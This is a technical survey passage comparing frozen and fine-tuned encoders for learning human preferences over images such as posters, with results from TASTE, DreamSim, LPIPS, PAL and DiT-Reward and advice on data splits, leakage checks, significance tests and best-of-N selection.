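Few experiments vary only whether the encoder is trained. Most also change the head, the data or the number of trainable weights, which can affect the results as much as freezing the encoder does.

Experiments with a few hundred labels or fewer gave mixed results. Fine-tuning on 300 crowd photographs hurt four of seven encoders and helped three. With at most 190 comparisons, SIRL's encoder did best when frozen, while the encoders it was compared with did best when fine-tuned on the comparisons. On Atari, with 66 comparisons, encoders trained on preferences clearly beat purely self-supervised ones on three of five games. The larger experiments used from 4,320 to more than a million pairs.

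### TASTE: 4,320 pairs of designs

In *TASTE*, Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) report the experiment closest to the poster example. They gave four image generators written briefs for posters, logos, flyers and similar work. Professional designers then compared the results in pairs on nine criteria, such as typography, colour harmony and overall preference. Each criterion had 80 briefs, and the four results for each brief formed six pairs, for 4,320 pairs in total. Five designers judged every pair, with one panel for the aesthetic criteria and another for fidelity to the brief. The 21,600 judgements took about 145 hours at roughly $90 an hour, or about 60 cents each.

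The encoder was Qwen3-VL-Embedding-2B, which embeds both text and images. For each criterion, a separate small neural head took the embeddings of the brief and the image and returned a utility. Each head learned from fewer than 480 pairs, so this is also one of the few experiments with about as much data as a small project would have. The table gives accuracy on held-out pairs, overall and by how the five designers voted.

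| Model | All pairs | 5–0 votes | 4–1 votes | 3–2 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder, utility head | 0.583 | 0.677 | 0.564 | 0.558 |
| Encoder with a low-rank adapter | 0.528 | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Frozen encoder, head that sees both images | 0.611 | 0.653 | 0.600 | 0.602 |

Changing the utility head's width, its penalties or the form of the labels moved its accuracy by only about 0.01. The adapter lowered accuracy by 0.055, which is consistent with overfitting a small dataset. But this is one experiment, and the paper gives neither the adapter's settings nor the size of the held-out set. The adapter's correction starts at zero, so if one fits the head first, the model with an adapter starts out identical to the frozen one. Early stopping should then prevent a large drop. The result may therefore reflect poor settings more than a weakness of adapters.

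The head that sees both images scored 0.028 higher than the utility head. A difference between two utilities can express a rule such as "a wins because its text is legible and b's isn't", contrary to what Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues argue, because legible text can add to a poster's utility. Circular preferences are also unlikely to explain the gain, because no designer's choices in the released data form a circle. About two thirds of the gain came from pairs that split 3–2, where the votes contain the least information, and accuracy on unanimous pairs fell. If the researchers held out a fifth of the pairs, each score has a standard error of about 0.017, so the gain could be due to chance. The head that sees both images also doesn't produce a utility for sorting posters.

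Existing models did worse than either frozen head. HPSv2.1, an update of Human Preference Score v2 trained on more than 640,000 comparisons, agreed with the designers' majority on 54.3% of pairs. PickScore, another CLIP encoder fine-tuned on comparisons of generated images, agreed on 52.2%. Six general vision-language models asked to pick the better design agreed on between 50.9% and 53.9%. HPSv2.1 and PickScore were trained on photo-style images, so their low scores are evidence of unsuitable training data and don't show that training an encoder is harmful.

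### How high could a model score on TASTE?

Designers disagree, so no model can predict all their choices. In TASTE, all five agreed on 17.3% of pairs, 36.1% split 4–1 and 46.6% split 3–2. In a 4–1 pair, a randomly chosen designer is on the majority's side 80% of the time. Averaging over all pairs gives

0.173 × 1 + 0.361 × 0.8 + 0.466 × 0.6 = 0.741

A model that always predicted the majority vote would match 74.1% of the individual votes, the highest score possible. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues call this the single-rater ceiling and place their best model 13 points below it.

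However, 0.741 overstates how well one designer predicts the others, because each designer's own vote counts toward the majority. Five designers flipping coins would score 0.688. The paper describes 0.741 as one designer's agreement with the majority of the other four, but that agreement averages 0.60 over all pairs if a tie counts as half. It is lower because when the panel splits 3–2, the other four are tied 2–2 for a designer on the winning side and 3–1 against a designer on the losing side. A model with an accuracy of 0.611 therefore predicts the panel about as well as one more designer would.

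A good model can still predict designers' choices better than a single designer can, because it can learn what designers have in common and ignore one person's quirks. Two designers chosen at random agree on 57.6% of the pairs. If every pair were equally contested, designers would split about 70% to 30% on each, and the best possible model would predict a new designer's choice 70% of the time and a five-person majority 83% of the time. Real pairs vary in how contested they are, which lowers both limits. Because the noise ceiling differs between single votes and majorities, a model's score is hard to interpret without knowing which it was tested against.

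### Street-view comparisons

For *AI-EDI-SPACE*, Gowaikar, Berard and colleagues (2024) collected 19,990 comparisons of street views in Montreal. Residents judged which of two places better met one of 35 criteria, such as "inviting" or "green", giving about 570 comparisons per criterion. The model was a pretrained encoder with a head of one or two layers, and the researchers tried four encoders, including DINOv2.

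The paper describes training the head but doesn't state whether the encoder stayed frozen. It also doesn't compare frozen and trained encoders, so it isn't evidence for either approach. Its best setup reached 48.0% accuracy, or 49.7% with an extra embedding for each participant, and accuracy on some criteria was close to random.

The encoder may explain the low accuracy, but so may the way participants reported their preferences. They showed how strong each preference was by moving a cursor between −1 and 1, and the model learned to match the cursor's position. People who kept the cursor near the middle were easier to predict, so accuracy depended partly on how participants used the cursor.

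### DreamSim: similarity to a reference image

Studies of image similarity offer cleaner comparisons of frozen and trained encoders. A person sees a reference image and two variations, and picks the variation that is more like the reference. The model predicts the variation whose embedding is closer to that of the reference. These judgements don't measure utility, since a blurred photograph can be the right answer when the reference is blurred too, but they do test how well an encoder adapts to human judgement.

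DreamSim, a similarity measure from 2023, was trained on 15,941 such triplets. The three images in each triplet came from the same generator and showed the same kind of object, but differed in pose, colour, shape and similar details. A triplet stayed in the dataset only if at least six people judged it and all agreed, which removed about 80% of the original 100,000. The table gives several encoders' accuracy on 2,120 new triplets.

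| Encoder | Frozen, no training | Frozen, with a trained head | Low-rank adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 83.1% | 87.3% | 93.9% |
| OpenCLIP | 87.6% | 89.9% | 95.5% |
| DINO | 90.1% | 91.2% | 94.6% |
| MAE | 82.1% | 87.6% | 90.5% |
| CLIP, OpenCLIP and DINO together | 90.8% | 93.4% | 96.2% |

OpenCLIP is an open reproduction of CLIP, and MAE learns by rebuilding hidden parts of images. The head had one hidden layer, and the adapters had about 0.67% as many weights as the encoder. The adapters scored higher than the head with every encoder, and higher than full fine-tuning. In five repeated runs with the combined encoders, the head scored between 92.9% and 93.9% and the adapters between 95.1% and 96.3%, so chance doesn't explain the difference.

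TASTE gave the opposite order, but the two datasets differ in ways that favour adapters on DreamSim. DreamSim had more than thirty times as many training examples as each TASTE head, and its labels contained almost no disagreement, so an encoder trained on them has few contradictory votes to memorise. In TASTE, the votes on nearly half the pairs split 3–2.

*Don't Judge Before You CLIP* (2025) compared the same options on tasks closer to utility, including image quality and the emotions that images evoke. Adapters again did best, a neural head on frozen CLIP came second, and full fine-tuning was clearly worst. These results support adjusting the encoder slightly rather than retraining all of it, at least when the pretrained embedding is already good.

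### Similarity on unfamiliar images

New triplets from the same source as the training data are an easy test. *Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (2024) distinguishes this test from two harder ones: new datasets for a familiar task and entirely new tasks. On one unfamiliar dataset, of small image patches with distortions such as blur and noise, DreamSim's training raised agreement with people for every encoder except MAE. It lowered agreement on another, THINGS, where people judge which objects are alike in concept. The images within each DreamSim triplet show the same kind of object, so the training favors sensitivity to appearance and does nothing to preserve differences in meaning.

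*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) attacked each model with tiny pixel changes chosen to fool it. The accuracy of DreamSim's combined encoders fell from 96.2% to below 1%. With the same kind of adapter, a CLIP encoder previously trained to resist such changes scored 95.0% without attacks and at least 84.5% with them. The two models were almost equally accurate without attacks, so accuracy without attacks didn't reveal the weakness. This weakness matters when someone uses the score as an optimisation target, because an image generator can also find changes that raise the score without improving the image.

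*The Many Senses of Visual Similarity* (2026) asked people about named aspects of similarity. Freezing the encoder cut accuracy at finding the odd one out from 63.8% to 45.6%, and accuracy on choices between two images from 75.9% to 72.9%. But the frozen version could only reweight the encoder's existing channels, so a larger head might have closed part of the gap. The study's best design stopped improving after 40% to 60% of the training data, when its accuracy was already close to the rate at which people agree with one another.

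### LPIPS: frozen, fine-tuned and from scratch

*The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (Zhang, Isola and colleagues, 2018), the older LPIPS study, used far more data and included a network trained from random weights. People compared two distorted versions of a 64 × 64 pixel patch with the original. The training set had about 151,000 pairs of distorted patches, with two judgements per pair.

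The researchers tested three networks pretrained to recognise objects. In the frozen version, they learned only one non-negative weight per channel, which came to 1,472 weights for the largest network. In two other versions, they fine-tuned each network or trained it from scratch. They compared the versions in two tests, one with the same kinds of distortion as the training set and one with the outputs of real programs that sharpen images, remove blur, add colour or create missing video frames. The table gives the share of human judgements each version matched, averaged over the three networks.

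| Version | Familiar distortions | Outputs of real programs |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen, no training | 76.8% | 63.9% |
| Frozen, learned channel weights | 79.3% | 64.8% |
| Trained from scratch | 80.0% | 64.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 80.7% | 64.3% |
| One person predicting another | 82.6% | 69.5% |

Fine-tuning did better than the frozen network with learned weights on familiar distortions but slightly worse on real outputs. Kumar and colleagues found the same pattern with shifted images, though here the reversal averages only half a point. On real outputs, fine-tuning lowered AlexNet's score from 65.3% to 64.3%, while the 0.1-point drop for VGG is too small to mean anything. The frozen network scored 1.4 points lower on familiar distortions, so the better choice depends on how much the images will change.

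Training a network from scratch worked surprisingly well, because 300,000 judgements on tiny patches were enough for it to learn the relevant features. The same approach wouldn't work with 300 comparisons of whole posters.

A model can beat the human score in the last row of the table by always predicting the majority's answer. If four of five people choose the first patch, a model that always predicts the first patch scores 80%, while a person who chooses it with a probability of 80% scores 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, on average.

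### Partial training on 137,000 comparisons

In the largest datasets, people compare images generated from the same text prompt. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares four ways of training a vision-language model with 2 billion weights on the ImageReward comparisons: full fine-tuning, training only the last four layers, and low-rank adapters of rank 8 and rank 2. Full fine-tuning predicted preferences best.

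They also tested whether the models could still match images to captions. Each question paired an image with a correct caption and a wrong one, which might swap two objects or miscount them, and the model had to score the correct caption higher. Partial training preserved slightly more of this ability than full training, but every version scored far below the original model.

The same loss appears in HPSv3, a successor to Human Preference Score v2 built by fine-tuning a model with 7 billion weights on more than a million comparisons. After fine-tuning, accuracy rose from 56.6% to 66.8% on the ImageReward test, but fell from 89.4% to 76.5% at choosing captions and from 97.0% to 85.9% on questions about where objects are.

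Su and colleagues conclude that preference training makes the model forget, but their caption test may overstate the damage. Both images in a training comparison share a prompt, so the training doesn't determine how scores for different prompts compare, as with the separate groups of concert and film posters. The caption test depends on comparing scores across prompts, so a model could recognise the swapped objects perfectly and still fail.

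Two of the paper's results fit this explanation. First, the models did worse on captions early in training than they did later. Gradual forgetting wouldn't be expected to produce this pattern, but a newly added head might, because it starts with arbitrary differences between prompts. Second, when the model's own probability of answering "yes" to "Is this a good image of…?" replaced the new head, accuracy on captions started near the original level and declined only mildly, though this version predicted preferences about 2 points less accurately. Fitting probes to the embeddings before and after training would show how much information the encoder itself had lost.

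The remedy addresses both possible causes by adding training pairs that share an image but have different captions, taken from existing collections of questions about images. This improved both caption choice and preference prediction without new human judgements. Averaging the original and fine-tuned weights, a common way to reduce forgetting, improved neither.

### PAL: a small head against a fine-tuned CLIP

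A head on a frozen encoder can match a fully trained encoder even when the dataset is large. In *PAL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer networks on image and prompt embeddings from a frozen CLIP encoder. They compared these with PickScore, a fine-tuned CLIP encoder of the same size as the frozen one. Both learned from the first version of Pick-a-Pic, which contains more than half a million comparisons by users of an image generator.

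The second version of the test set includes 10,587 pairs that also appear in the first version's training or validation data, so Chen and colleagues report those pairs separately from the 7,804 new ones.

| Model | Trained weights | Version 1 test | Version 2, new pairs | Version 2, overlapping pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without preference training | none | 59.2% | 62.6% | 58.6% |
| PickScore, trained encoder | 986 million | 71.9% | 68.0% | 74.2% |
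| PAL, frozen encoder | 6.3 million | 71.1% | 70.0% | 79.3% |

PickScore was slightly better on the first test and PAL was 2 points better on the new pairs, so neither approach has a clear overall advantage. HPSv2.1, which was trained on other comparisons, scored 66.7% on the first test. PickScore and PAL differ in their heads as well as their encoders. PAL can represent each user as a mixture of several types of taste, although Chen and colleagues report that a single type was enough to beat PickScore on this dataset.

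Freezing the encoder doesn't prevent memorisation. PAL scored 9 points higher on the overlapping pairs than on new pairs, while PickScore scored 6 points higher. A PAL model trained on the second version scored 68.7% on the overlapping pairs and 70.5% on the new ones, so the overlapping pairs aren't easier. PAL's ten passes through the data may have contributed. A head with 6.3 million weights is small next to CLIP but has ample capacity to memorise.

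Chen and colleagues also used PickScore as the frozen encoder. After training on the second version, this model reached 70.2% on new pairs, compared with 70.5% for ordinary CLIP. PickScore's encoder had already been fine-tuned on half a million comparisons, but this did not make the new head more accurate.

The same method gave a very different result on text. Chen and colleagues used pairs of summaries with artificial preferences, in which most users favoured the longer summary and a minority the shorter. A small network on a frozen encoder predicted 79.5% of choices correctly, and training the encoder too raised this to 92.8%. For new users, whose choices were not used in training and whose tastes were inferred from ten comparisons each, the scores were 74.7% with the frozen encoder and 91.6% with the trained one. An embedding designed to capture meaning may encode length poorly, because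 two summaries of different lengths can mean the same thing.

### The current leaders

The models that now predict image preferences best all train the encoder. In *DiT-Reward*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (June 2026) built a utility model from the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has about 8 billion weights. They averaged the image features in each of four layers and passed the averages to a small neural head. They trained the model on the same mixture of comparisons used for HPSv3. They also trained a version with the generator frozen, which provides the largest direct comparison of frozen and trained encoders on images. The table gives accuracy on four test sets of human choices. MPS, another fine-tuned model, predicts several dimensions of preference.

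| Model | HPDv3 | HPDv2 | Pick-a-Pic | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-Reward, trained | 77.6% | 85.6% | 66.7% | 67.0% |
| DiT-Reward, frozen | 72.3% | 78.0% | 60.9% | 57.5% |
| HPSv3 | 76.9% | 85.4% | 65.1% | 66.8% |
| PickScore | 65.6% | 79.8% | 70.5% | 61.6% |
| HPSv2 | 65.3% | 83.3% | 63.8% | 65.7% |
| MPS | 64.3% | 83.5% | 63.1% | 67.5% |
| ImageReward | 58.6% | 74.0% | 61.1% | 65.1% |
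| CLIP without preference training | 48.6% | 65.1% | 60.8% | 57.1% |

Training the generator's weights improved accuracy by 5 to 10 points on every test. On ImageReward and Pick-a-Pic, the frozen version did no better than CLIP with no preference training. On HPDv3, which contains images from newer generators, the frozen version beat every older fine-tuned model except HPSv3, probably in part because it had learned from comparisons of similar images. PickScore did best on Pick-a-Pic, the dataset it was trained on. A difference of a few points between two published models may therefore be due more to the training data than to the encoder.

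PAL's frozen CLIP encoder scored 71.1% on Pick-a-Pic, about 10 points above the frozen generator. The test and training sets weren't identical, but the gap is large. CLIP is pretrained to match images to text, which helps when people are judging how well an image fits a prompt. Yang, Ma and colleagues found that their model was weaker than HPSv3 at judging this fit. The benefit of training an encoder thus depends on how well its pretraining already suits the choices being predicted.

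The encoder also affects how a utility model fails when its score is optimised. Two outside language models judged images from generators trained to maximise either DiT-Reward or HPSv3, and both preferred the DiT-Reward images at every checkpoint compared. Eventually both generators began to exploit their utility models. HPSv3 led to excessive saturation and contrast, while DiT-Reward led to muted colours and faces that didn't belong in the picture. Both utility models were trained on the same comparisons, so the preference data alone can't explain the different errors.

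More comparisons continue to help large utility models. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) trained an image generator using utility models trained on about 10,000, 100,000 and 500,000 human votes, and the generator improved with each increase in votes. In the earlier experiment on chatbot answers, however, a larger training set didn't help the frozen encoder.

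## Testing both on your own comparisons and choosing between them

On DreamSim's similarity judgements, adapting the encoder did better than fitting only a head, but it did worse on TASTE's design comparisons. Published results therefore can't show which approach will do better on a new collection of posters, but a few hundred comparisons are enough to try both. A test of that size will reveal a large difference but usually miss a small one.

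### Splitting the comparisons

Test comparisons should differ from training comparisons in the same way that future comparisons will. If the model will score new posters, no test poster should appear in the training data. The same applies to briefs if it will score posters for new briefs, and to people if it will serve new people.

A random split of the pairs doesn't test how well a model predicts utility for new posters when each poster appears in several pairs. If the training set shows that a beats b and b beats c, a model that has memorised a utility for each poster will predict that a beats c in the test set, whatever the posters look like. In an extreme case, 40 posters have random utilities unrelated to their appearance, and people compare all 780 pairs. If a random fifth of the pairs goes to the test set, each poster still has about 31 training comparisons. A model with one free number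 per poster then predicts the test pairs well, but it can't predict the utility of a 41st poster.

In TASTE, each design appears in three of the six pairs for its brief, so all six pairs belong on the same side of the split. Zhu, Hirsch and colleagues consider any accuracy above 78% on their data a probable sign of leakage.

Biologists have the same problem when they predict which proteins interact. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* separates test pairs by whether both proteins, one protein or neither appear in the training set. *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks* describes the finding that models score significantly better when the items in test pairs also appear in training.

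Testing a model on new posters requires pairs in which neither poster appears in the training set, and random pairing leaves few of them. If we hold out a fifth of the posters, both posters are new in only 4% of random pairs. Out of 400 comparisons, that leaves 16 for testing. Another 128 pair a training poster with a held-out one, so they can't be used for either training or testing. It is better to plan the split before collecting any comparisons, either by using each poster in only one comparison or by dividing the posters into ten groups and comparing only within groups. With a linear head, using ten groups loses information about at most nine directions in the embedding space.

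*Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (Kirin, 2026) corrects errors of this kind in an earlier version of the same study. A linear probe on a frozen language model had seemed to pick the preferred reply 84.5% of the time, but its test data came from its own training pairs. On properly separated pairs, its accuracy is 61.5%. A second model, which took both replies at once, was 94.9% accurate when the preferred reply always came first and 19.2% accurate when it always came second. Averaging its scores over both orders gives 64.7% accuracy. Any head that takes both embeddings at once can have this order bias unless its design makes the order irrelevant, but a utility head can't, because it scores each output separately.

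Near-duplicates, such as two posters made from one template, leak too. *Data Leakage in Visual Datasets* (2025) found that models memorise near-identical images as well as identical ones. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) looked for such images by computing a 256-bit fingerprint of each image and flagging pairs whose fingerprints differed in at most 10 bits.

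Their results show how leakage can reverse a comparison between frozen and trained encoders. They fitted a linear head to a frozen vision-language model, using captions and automatically altered copies of them. They also fine-tuned the whole model on 15,000 existing comparisons. On a benchmark of 1,247 pairs, the fine-tuned model scored 73.5% and the frozen model 70.9%. But 326 of those pairs overlapped with the fine-tuned model's training data, and on the other 921 the frozen model scored 74.7% and the fine-tuned model 72.7%. However, the two models had learned from different data. When a head was fitted to the same 15,000 comparisons with the encoder frozen, it scored 67.2% on the 921 pairs, so training the encoder helped with those data.

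Text prompts need the same check. *From Soft Targets to Reward Signals* (2026) dropped 2,245 of 24,806 comparisons from its final test because their prompts also appeared elsewhere in the data.

*On the Role of Individual Differences in Current Approaches* (2025) points out that researchers usually split by image when training a general model of taste and by user when adapting it to individuals. The adapted model's test set can then include images the general model was trained on. Anyone who trains a shared encoder on old clients and tests it on a new one should also use test posters that the encoder hasn't seen.

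### Tuning both models with equal care

With 400 comparisons, cross-validation makes better use of the data than a single split:

1. Divide the briefs into ten groups of about 40 comparisons each, and hold out one group at a time.
2. Within the other nine groups, set some briefs aside for validation and try the same number of settings for each approach, say 20. For the frozen encoder, vary the penalty, the normalisation and the layer that supplies the embedding. For the trained encoder, fit the head first, then vary the learning rate, the number of passes and the rank of the adapter.
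3. Choose the settings with the lowest Bradley–Terry loss on the validation comparisons. With so few comparisons, the loss is usually a steadier guide than accuracy.
4. Refit both models on all nine groups with the chosen settings, and predict the tenth.
5. Repeat with about five random seeds, giving both models the same splits each time.

Every comparison then has a prediction from each approach, made without any comparison from the same brief. The validation scores can't replace these predictions, because choosing the setting with the best score favors settings that scored well by chance. With 80 validation comparisons and a true accuracy of 60%, each score has a standard error of 5.5 points. If 20 equally good models made independent errors, the best score would be about 10 points too high on average. Settings of one model make similar errors, so the real bias is smaller, but it grows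 with the number of settings.

A comparison is most likely to be unfair if it tries too few adapter settings, because a poor learning rate or too many passes over the data can hurt an adapter much more than a head. Trying hundreds of heads is easy because each trains in seconds, but the extra heads seldom help. Li, Fan and colleagues tried 540 combinations of learning rate, temperature and penalty for their linear head, and choosing among them changed benchmark accuracy by 0.03 points. The head's settings also hardly mattered in TASTE.

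### Replacing the answers with coin flips

A model that can reproduce random answers can also reproduce the noise in real ones. You can measure this by replacing every training answer with a coin flip, refitting the model with its chosen settings, and recording the share of flips it reproduces. If the share is near 100%, you can't tell what the model has learned from its accuracy on the real training comparisons. With the trained encoder, it helps to record the share after every pass. If it climbs from 60% to 95% between the third and tenth pass, ten passes on the real answers are probably too many.

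A high share isn't a reason to reject a model. When the embedding has more dimensions than you have comparisons, even a well-penalised head reproduces more than half of the flips, and that head may still predict new comparisons best.

You can check for leakage by giving each poster a random utility, letting the poster with the higher one win every comparison, and running the whole procedure again. Held-out accuracy should average 50%. If it is clearly higher, some posters appear on both sides of the split. This check misses near-duplicates because each gets its own random utility. Coin flips don't reveal leakage because reversing every flip reverses all of a linear head's predictions, so its accuracy on the real test answers averages 50% with or without a leak.

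### Telling a real difference from chance

With 200 test pairs and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 3.5 points, so the true accuracy could plausibly be from 53% to 67%. If two models with accuracies near 60% were tested on separate sets of this size, the difference between their accuracies would have a standard error of 4.9 points.

Testing both models on the same pairs is more precise, because only the pairs on which they disagree affect the difference in accuracy. Suppose they disagree on 40 of the 200 pairs, and the frozen model is right on 26 of those and the trained model on 14. The frozen model is then 6 points more accurate. If the two were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin flip, and by the two-sided sign test, a split at least this uneven in either direction has a probability of about 0.08. The difference has a standard error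 of √40/200, or 3.2 points, so its 95% range is about 0 to 12 points.

If the models disagree on a fifth of all pairs, you need about 435 test pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points, and about 1,740 for a difference of 3 points. Kirin compared two small networks on 8,000 pairs and found a difference of 0.7 points, with a 95% range from 0.0 to 1.4. A project's 400 comparisons are therefore unlikely to be enough to rank two good models reliably.

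The sign test assumes that the pairs are independent, which is false if a few people or briefs supply many of them. One can instead resample whole briefs, with replacement, a few thousand times and recompute the difference each time. If the model must work for new people, one would resample people instead. Extra seeds average out the randomness of training, but they don't help with this problem because running ten seeds on 200 test pairs still leaves only 200 test pairs.

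### Learning curves and the crossover

A learning curve shows how error falls as the number of training comparisons grows. Repeating the procedure with random subsets of, say, 90, 180 and 360 training comparisons, using the same subsets for both models, gives a curve for each. The error on each curve consists of a floor, which remains however much data one collects, and a part that shrinks with more data. The frozen encoder has the higher floor if its embedding lacks something people care about, while the trained encoder has the larger shrinking part because it has more to learn.

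Here are two invented curves. Excess error means error above that of the best possible model, and n is the number of comparisons.

| Comparisons | Frozen: 0.06 + 20/n | Trained: 0.01 + 120/n |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.110 | 0.310 |
| 1,000 | 0.080 | 0.130 |
| 2,000 | 0.070 | 0.070 |
| 5,000 | 0.064 | 0.034 |
| 20,000 | 0.061 | 0.016 |

The curves cross where 100/n equals 0.05, at n = 2,000. A better frozen encoder with a floor of 0.03 would move the crossover to 5,000, and one with a floor of 0.01 would stay ahead at every n. Noisier answers also move the crossover to a larger n. If they double the 20 and the 120, the curves cross at 4,000.

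Real curves can look quite different from these invented ones. With 400 comparisons, the trained model in the example has an excess error of 0.31. If the best possible model is wrong 27% of the time, the trained model is wrong 58% of the time, which is worse than guessing. If training starts from pretrained weights and a fitted head, and stops early, the trained model should stay close to the frozen one when data are scarce. The two curves may then be close together at first and separate only with more comparisons.

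Error may also fall more slowly than 1/n. The curves 0.06 + 1/√n and 0.01 + 6/√n give the same errors at 400 comparisons as the invented ones, but they cross at 10,000. Measuring error at a single size therefore gives almost no information about where the curves cross. *Learning Curves for Analysis of Deep Networks* (2020) fits image classifiers' errors with the form α + ηn^(−γ), and finds that fixing γ at 0.5 and using only three training sizes gives similar estimates to the full fit. Three sizes are therefore a reasonable minimum, though the image labels were much less noisy than people's preferences.

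Error sometimes rises with more data. In *LCDB 1.1*, Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) measured learning curves for 28 classification methods on 265 tabular datasets. About 14% of the curves either got significantly worse at some point as data increased or improved unevenly, such as through a sudden drop in error. This happened with 5% of the curves for logistic regression and 28% of those for small neural networks. One known cause is a peak in error where the number of training examples equals the number of dimensions. For a head with 768 weights and too weak a penalty, adding comparisons could therefore increase error for a while. Yan and colleagues also note that formulas fitted to learning curves often do no better than simply picking the method that did best at the largest size tested. The curve is more useful for deciding whether to collect more comparisons than for choosing a model in advance.

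For chatbot answers, there is some evidence that the better method depends on how many comparisons you have and how reliable they are. In their paper on reusing embeddings, Sun, Shen and colleagues varied the number of comparisons from 500 to 10,000 and the share of wrong answers from about 5% to 45%. When comparisons were few or unreliable, small models on frozen embeddings did as well as or better than a language model with a low-rank adapter. With more and cleaner data, the adapted model improved more and pulled ahead on judgements of helpfulness, but the two stayed level on judgements of harmlessness. In the larger experiment by Yang, Ding and colleagues, which used 40,000 comparisons or more, the trained encoder was ahead throughout.

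### Testing the highest-scoring outputs

Most people who fit a utility want to pick the best of many new outputs, which is harder than predicting random pairs. Suppose posters' true utilities have a standard deviation of 1, the model's score is the true utility plus an independent error with the same standard deviation, and people always choose the poster with higher true utility. The model then predicts 75% of random pairs correctly. But the top-scoring poster out of 1,000 has an average score of 4.6 and an average true utility of only 2.3, because a poster usually needs a large positive error as well as high true utility to reach the top. Among the 20 highest-scoring posters, the model predicts only about 59% of pairs correctly because their scores are close together. One of those 20 still beats a randomly chosen poster about 91% of the time.

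Some loss of accuracy among the top posters is therefore normal, and the useful question is which model picks better ones. To find out:

1. Gather a pool of new posters, at least several hundred, from the source the model will really choose from.
2. Score the whole pool with both models and take the top 50 from each. Set aside the posters that both models picked.
3. Ask people to compare posters picked by the frozen model with posters picked by the trained model, in random order and without saying which is which.
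4. Ask them to compare each model's picks with random posters from the pool too. If the picks don't win clearly, neither model is ready to use.

In 100 direct comparisons, one model's picks must win at least 61 times for a two-sided p below 0.05. Looking at the picks also helps. A run of unusually bright posters suggests the model has learned a shortcut, and an odd top-ranked output may exploit an error in the model, as the idle player did in Beam Rider.

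Testing both methods on the same fixed pool of answers makes the comparison fair. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), which fits linear heads to a frozen language model, generated eight answers to each of 1,000 held-out prompts once and reused them for every method and for 50 random splits of the training data. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes picking the best of N outputs as a simple way to test a score. It also points out that only the order of the scores affects the result, which suits utilities because their scale is arbitrary.

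Few studies put frozen and trained encoders through the same selection test. Yang, Ding and colleagues trained several models on 20,000 comparisons and used them to pick the best of up to 405 answers. A model trained on a much larger set of comparisons then scored the chosen answers as a stand-in for people. With an encoder of 7 billion weights, ordinary joint training raised the stand-in's score by only 0.5, and the gain levelled off or shrank as the number of candidates grew, even though the trained model's own scores kept rising. With the additional text loss, the gain was 1.5. Reversing a quarter of the training answers made the problem worse for most models. Trained encoders are therefore at real risk of this failure, though a loss that preserves information reduced it.

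*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) found a formula for such curves. The true gain is d(α − βd), where d measures selection pressure and equals √(ln N − (N − 1)/N) for the best of N outputs. The gain rises to a peak and then falls. If the peak comes at the best of 100, the formula gives 92% of the peak gain at the best of 1,000 and zero gain only at about 5 million. Going past the peak therefore does fairly little harm when you pick from a fixed pool. Training a generator to maximise the score can do more harm, and in experiments by Yang, Ding and colleagues the true score began to fall early in training.

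Frozen heads also have problems when used to choose among candidates. Li, Fan and colleagues had two of them choose from 16 answers to each of 500 hard questions about images. The head on the smaller encoder picked a correct answer 77.6% of the time and the head on the larger encoder 74.0%, although the latter head had scored higher on the benchmark of human preferences. Random choice was correct 64.8% of the time. In another test, their heads nearly always ranked a caption above a copy with one error added, but couldn't tell which of 16 real captions was the most accurate. Similarly, a probe that separates tight from loose spacing on edited posters may be little help in choosing among finished designs.

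Retraining the head on the generator's own outputs did help. The labels for 3,462 pairs of outputs came from an automatic check for objects that a caption mentions but the image doesn't contain, and from checked answers to questions. The share of captions mentioning such objects was 5.1 points lower among those chosen with the new head than among the generator's default captions, but accuracy on the human benchmark fell from 67.9% to 61.5%. Because the same check supplied labels and measured the improvement, the captions may not have become better in other ways. Still, the result suggests collecting some comparisons among the outputs that the model will have to choose between. Any comparisons used for training can't also be used for testing.

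Selection changes the kind of output the model has to judge. Kumar and colleagues found that frozen encoders did better when test images differed a lot from the training images, which is a reason to expect heads trained on frozen embeddings to hold up well here, but their result is from image classification.

If you will use the score to train a generator, the only proper test is a short training run followed by human comparisons. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that ranking every output correctly always makes a score optimal for picking the best of N, but such a score can be worse for reinforcement learning than a less accurate one. This is because reinforcement learning depends on the gaps between scores as well as their order, and accuracy measures only the order.

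### What each approach costs

For one client and a few hundred comparisons, people's time usually costs more than computing. At TASTE's rate of about 60 cents per judgement, 400 comparisons cost about $240. Most of the computing for a trained encoder goes into tuning. Trying 20 settings with five seeds for each of ten groups takes 1,000 training runs. If training time scales with the number of comparisons, the speeds Sun, Shen and colleagues measured on 10,000 comparisons imply that 1,000 runs on 400 comparisons would take about two days on one GPU for a language model with an adapter, and about 20 minutes on a CPU for a small network on stored embeddings. Li, Fan and colleagues ran their 540 settings in about nine GPU-minutes once they had stored the frozen model's outputs.

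Stored embeddings also make selection tests faster. Sun, Shen and colleagues estimate that a standard test that picks the best of 500 answers takes more than 100 GPU-hours with a trained model of 2 billion weights. With stored embeddings, it takes about a minute.

The difference matters most when there are many clients. With a frozen encoder, 30 clients can share one set of embeddings, as TASTE's nine criteria do, and each client needs only a head of 768 weights, or 3 KB. If each client has its own adapter, every new poster must pass through 30 versions of the encoder, so 10,000 posters take 300,000 passes. Jointly training one encoder for all 30 clients avoids this, but every update changes the embeddings for all of them.

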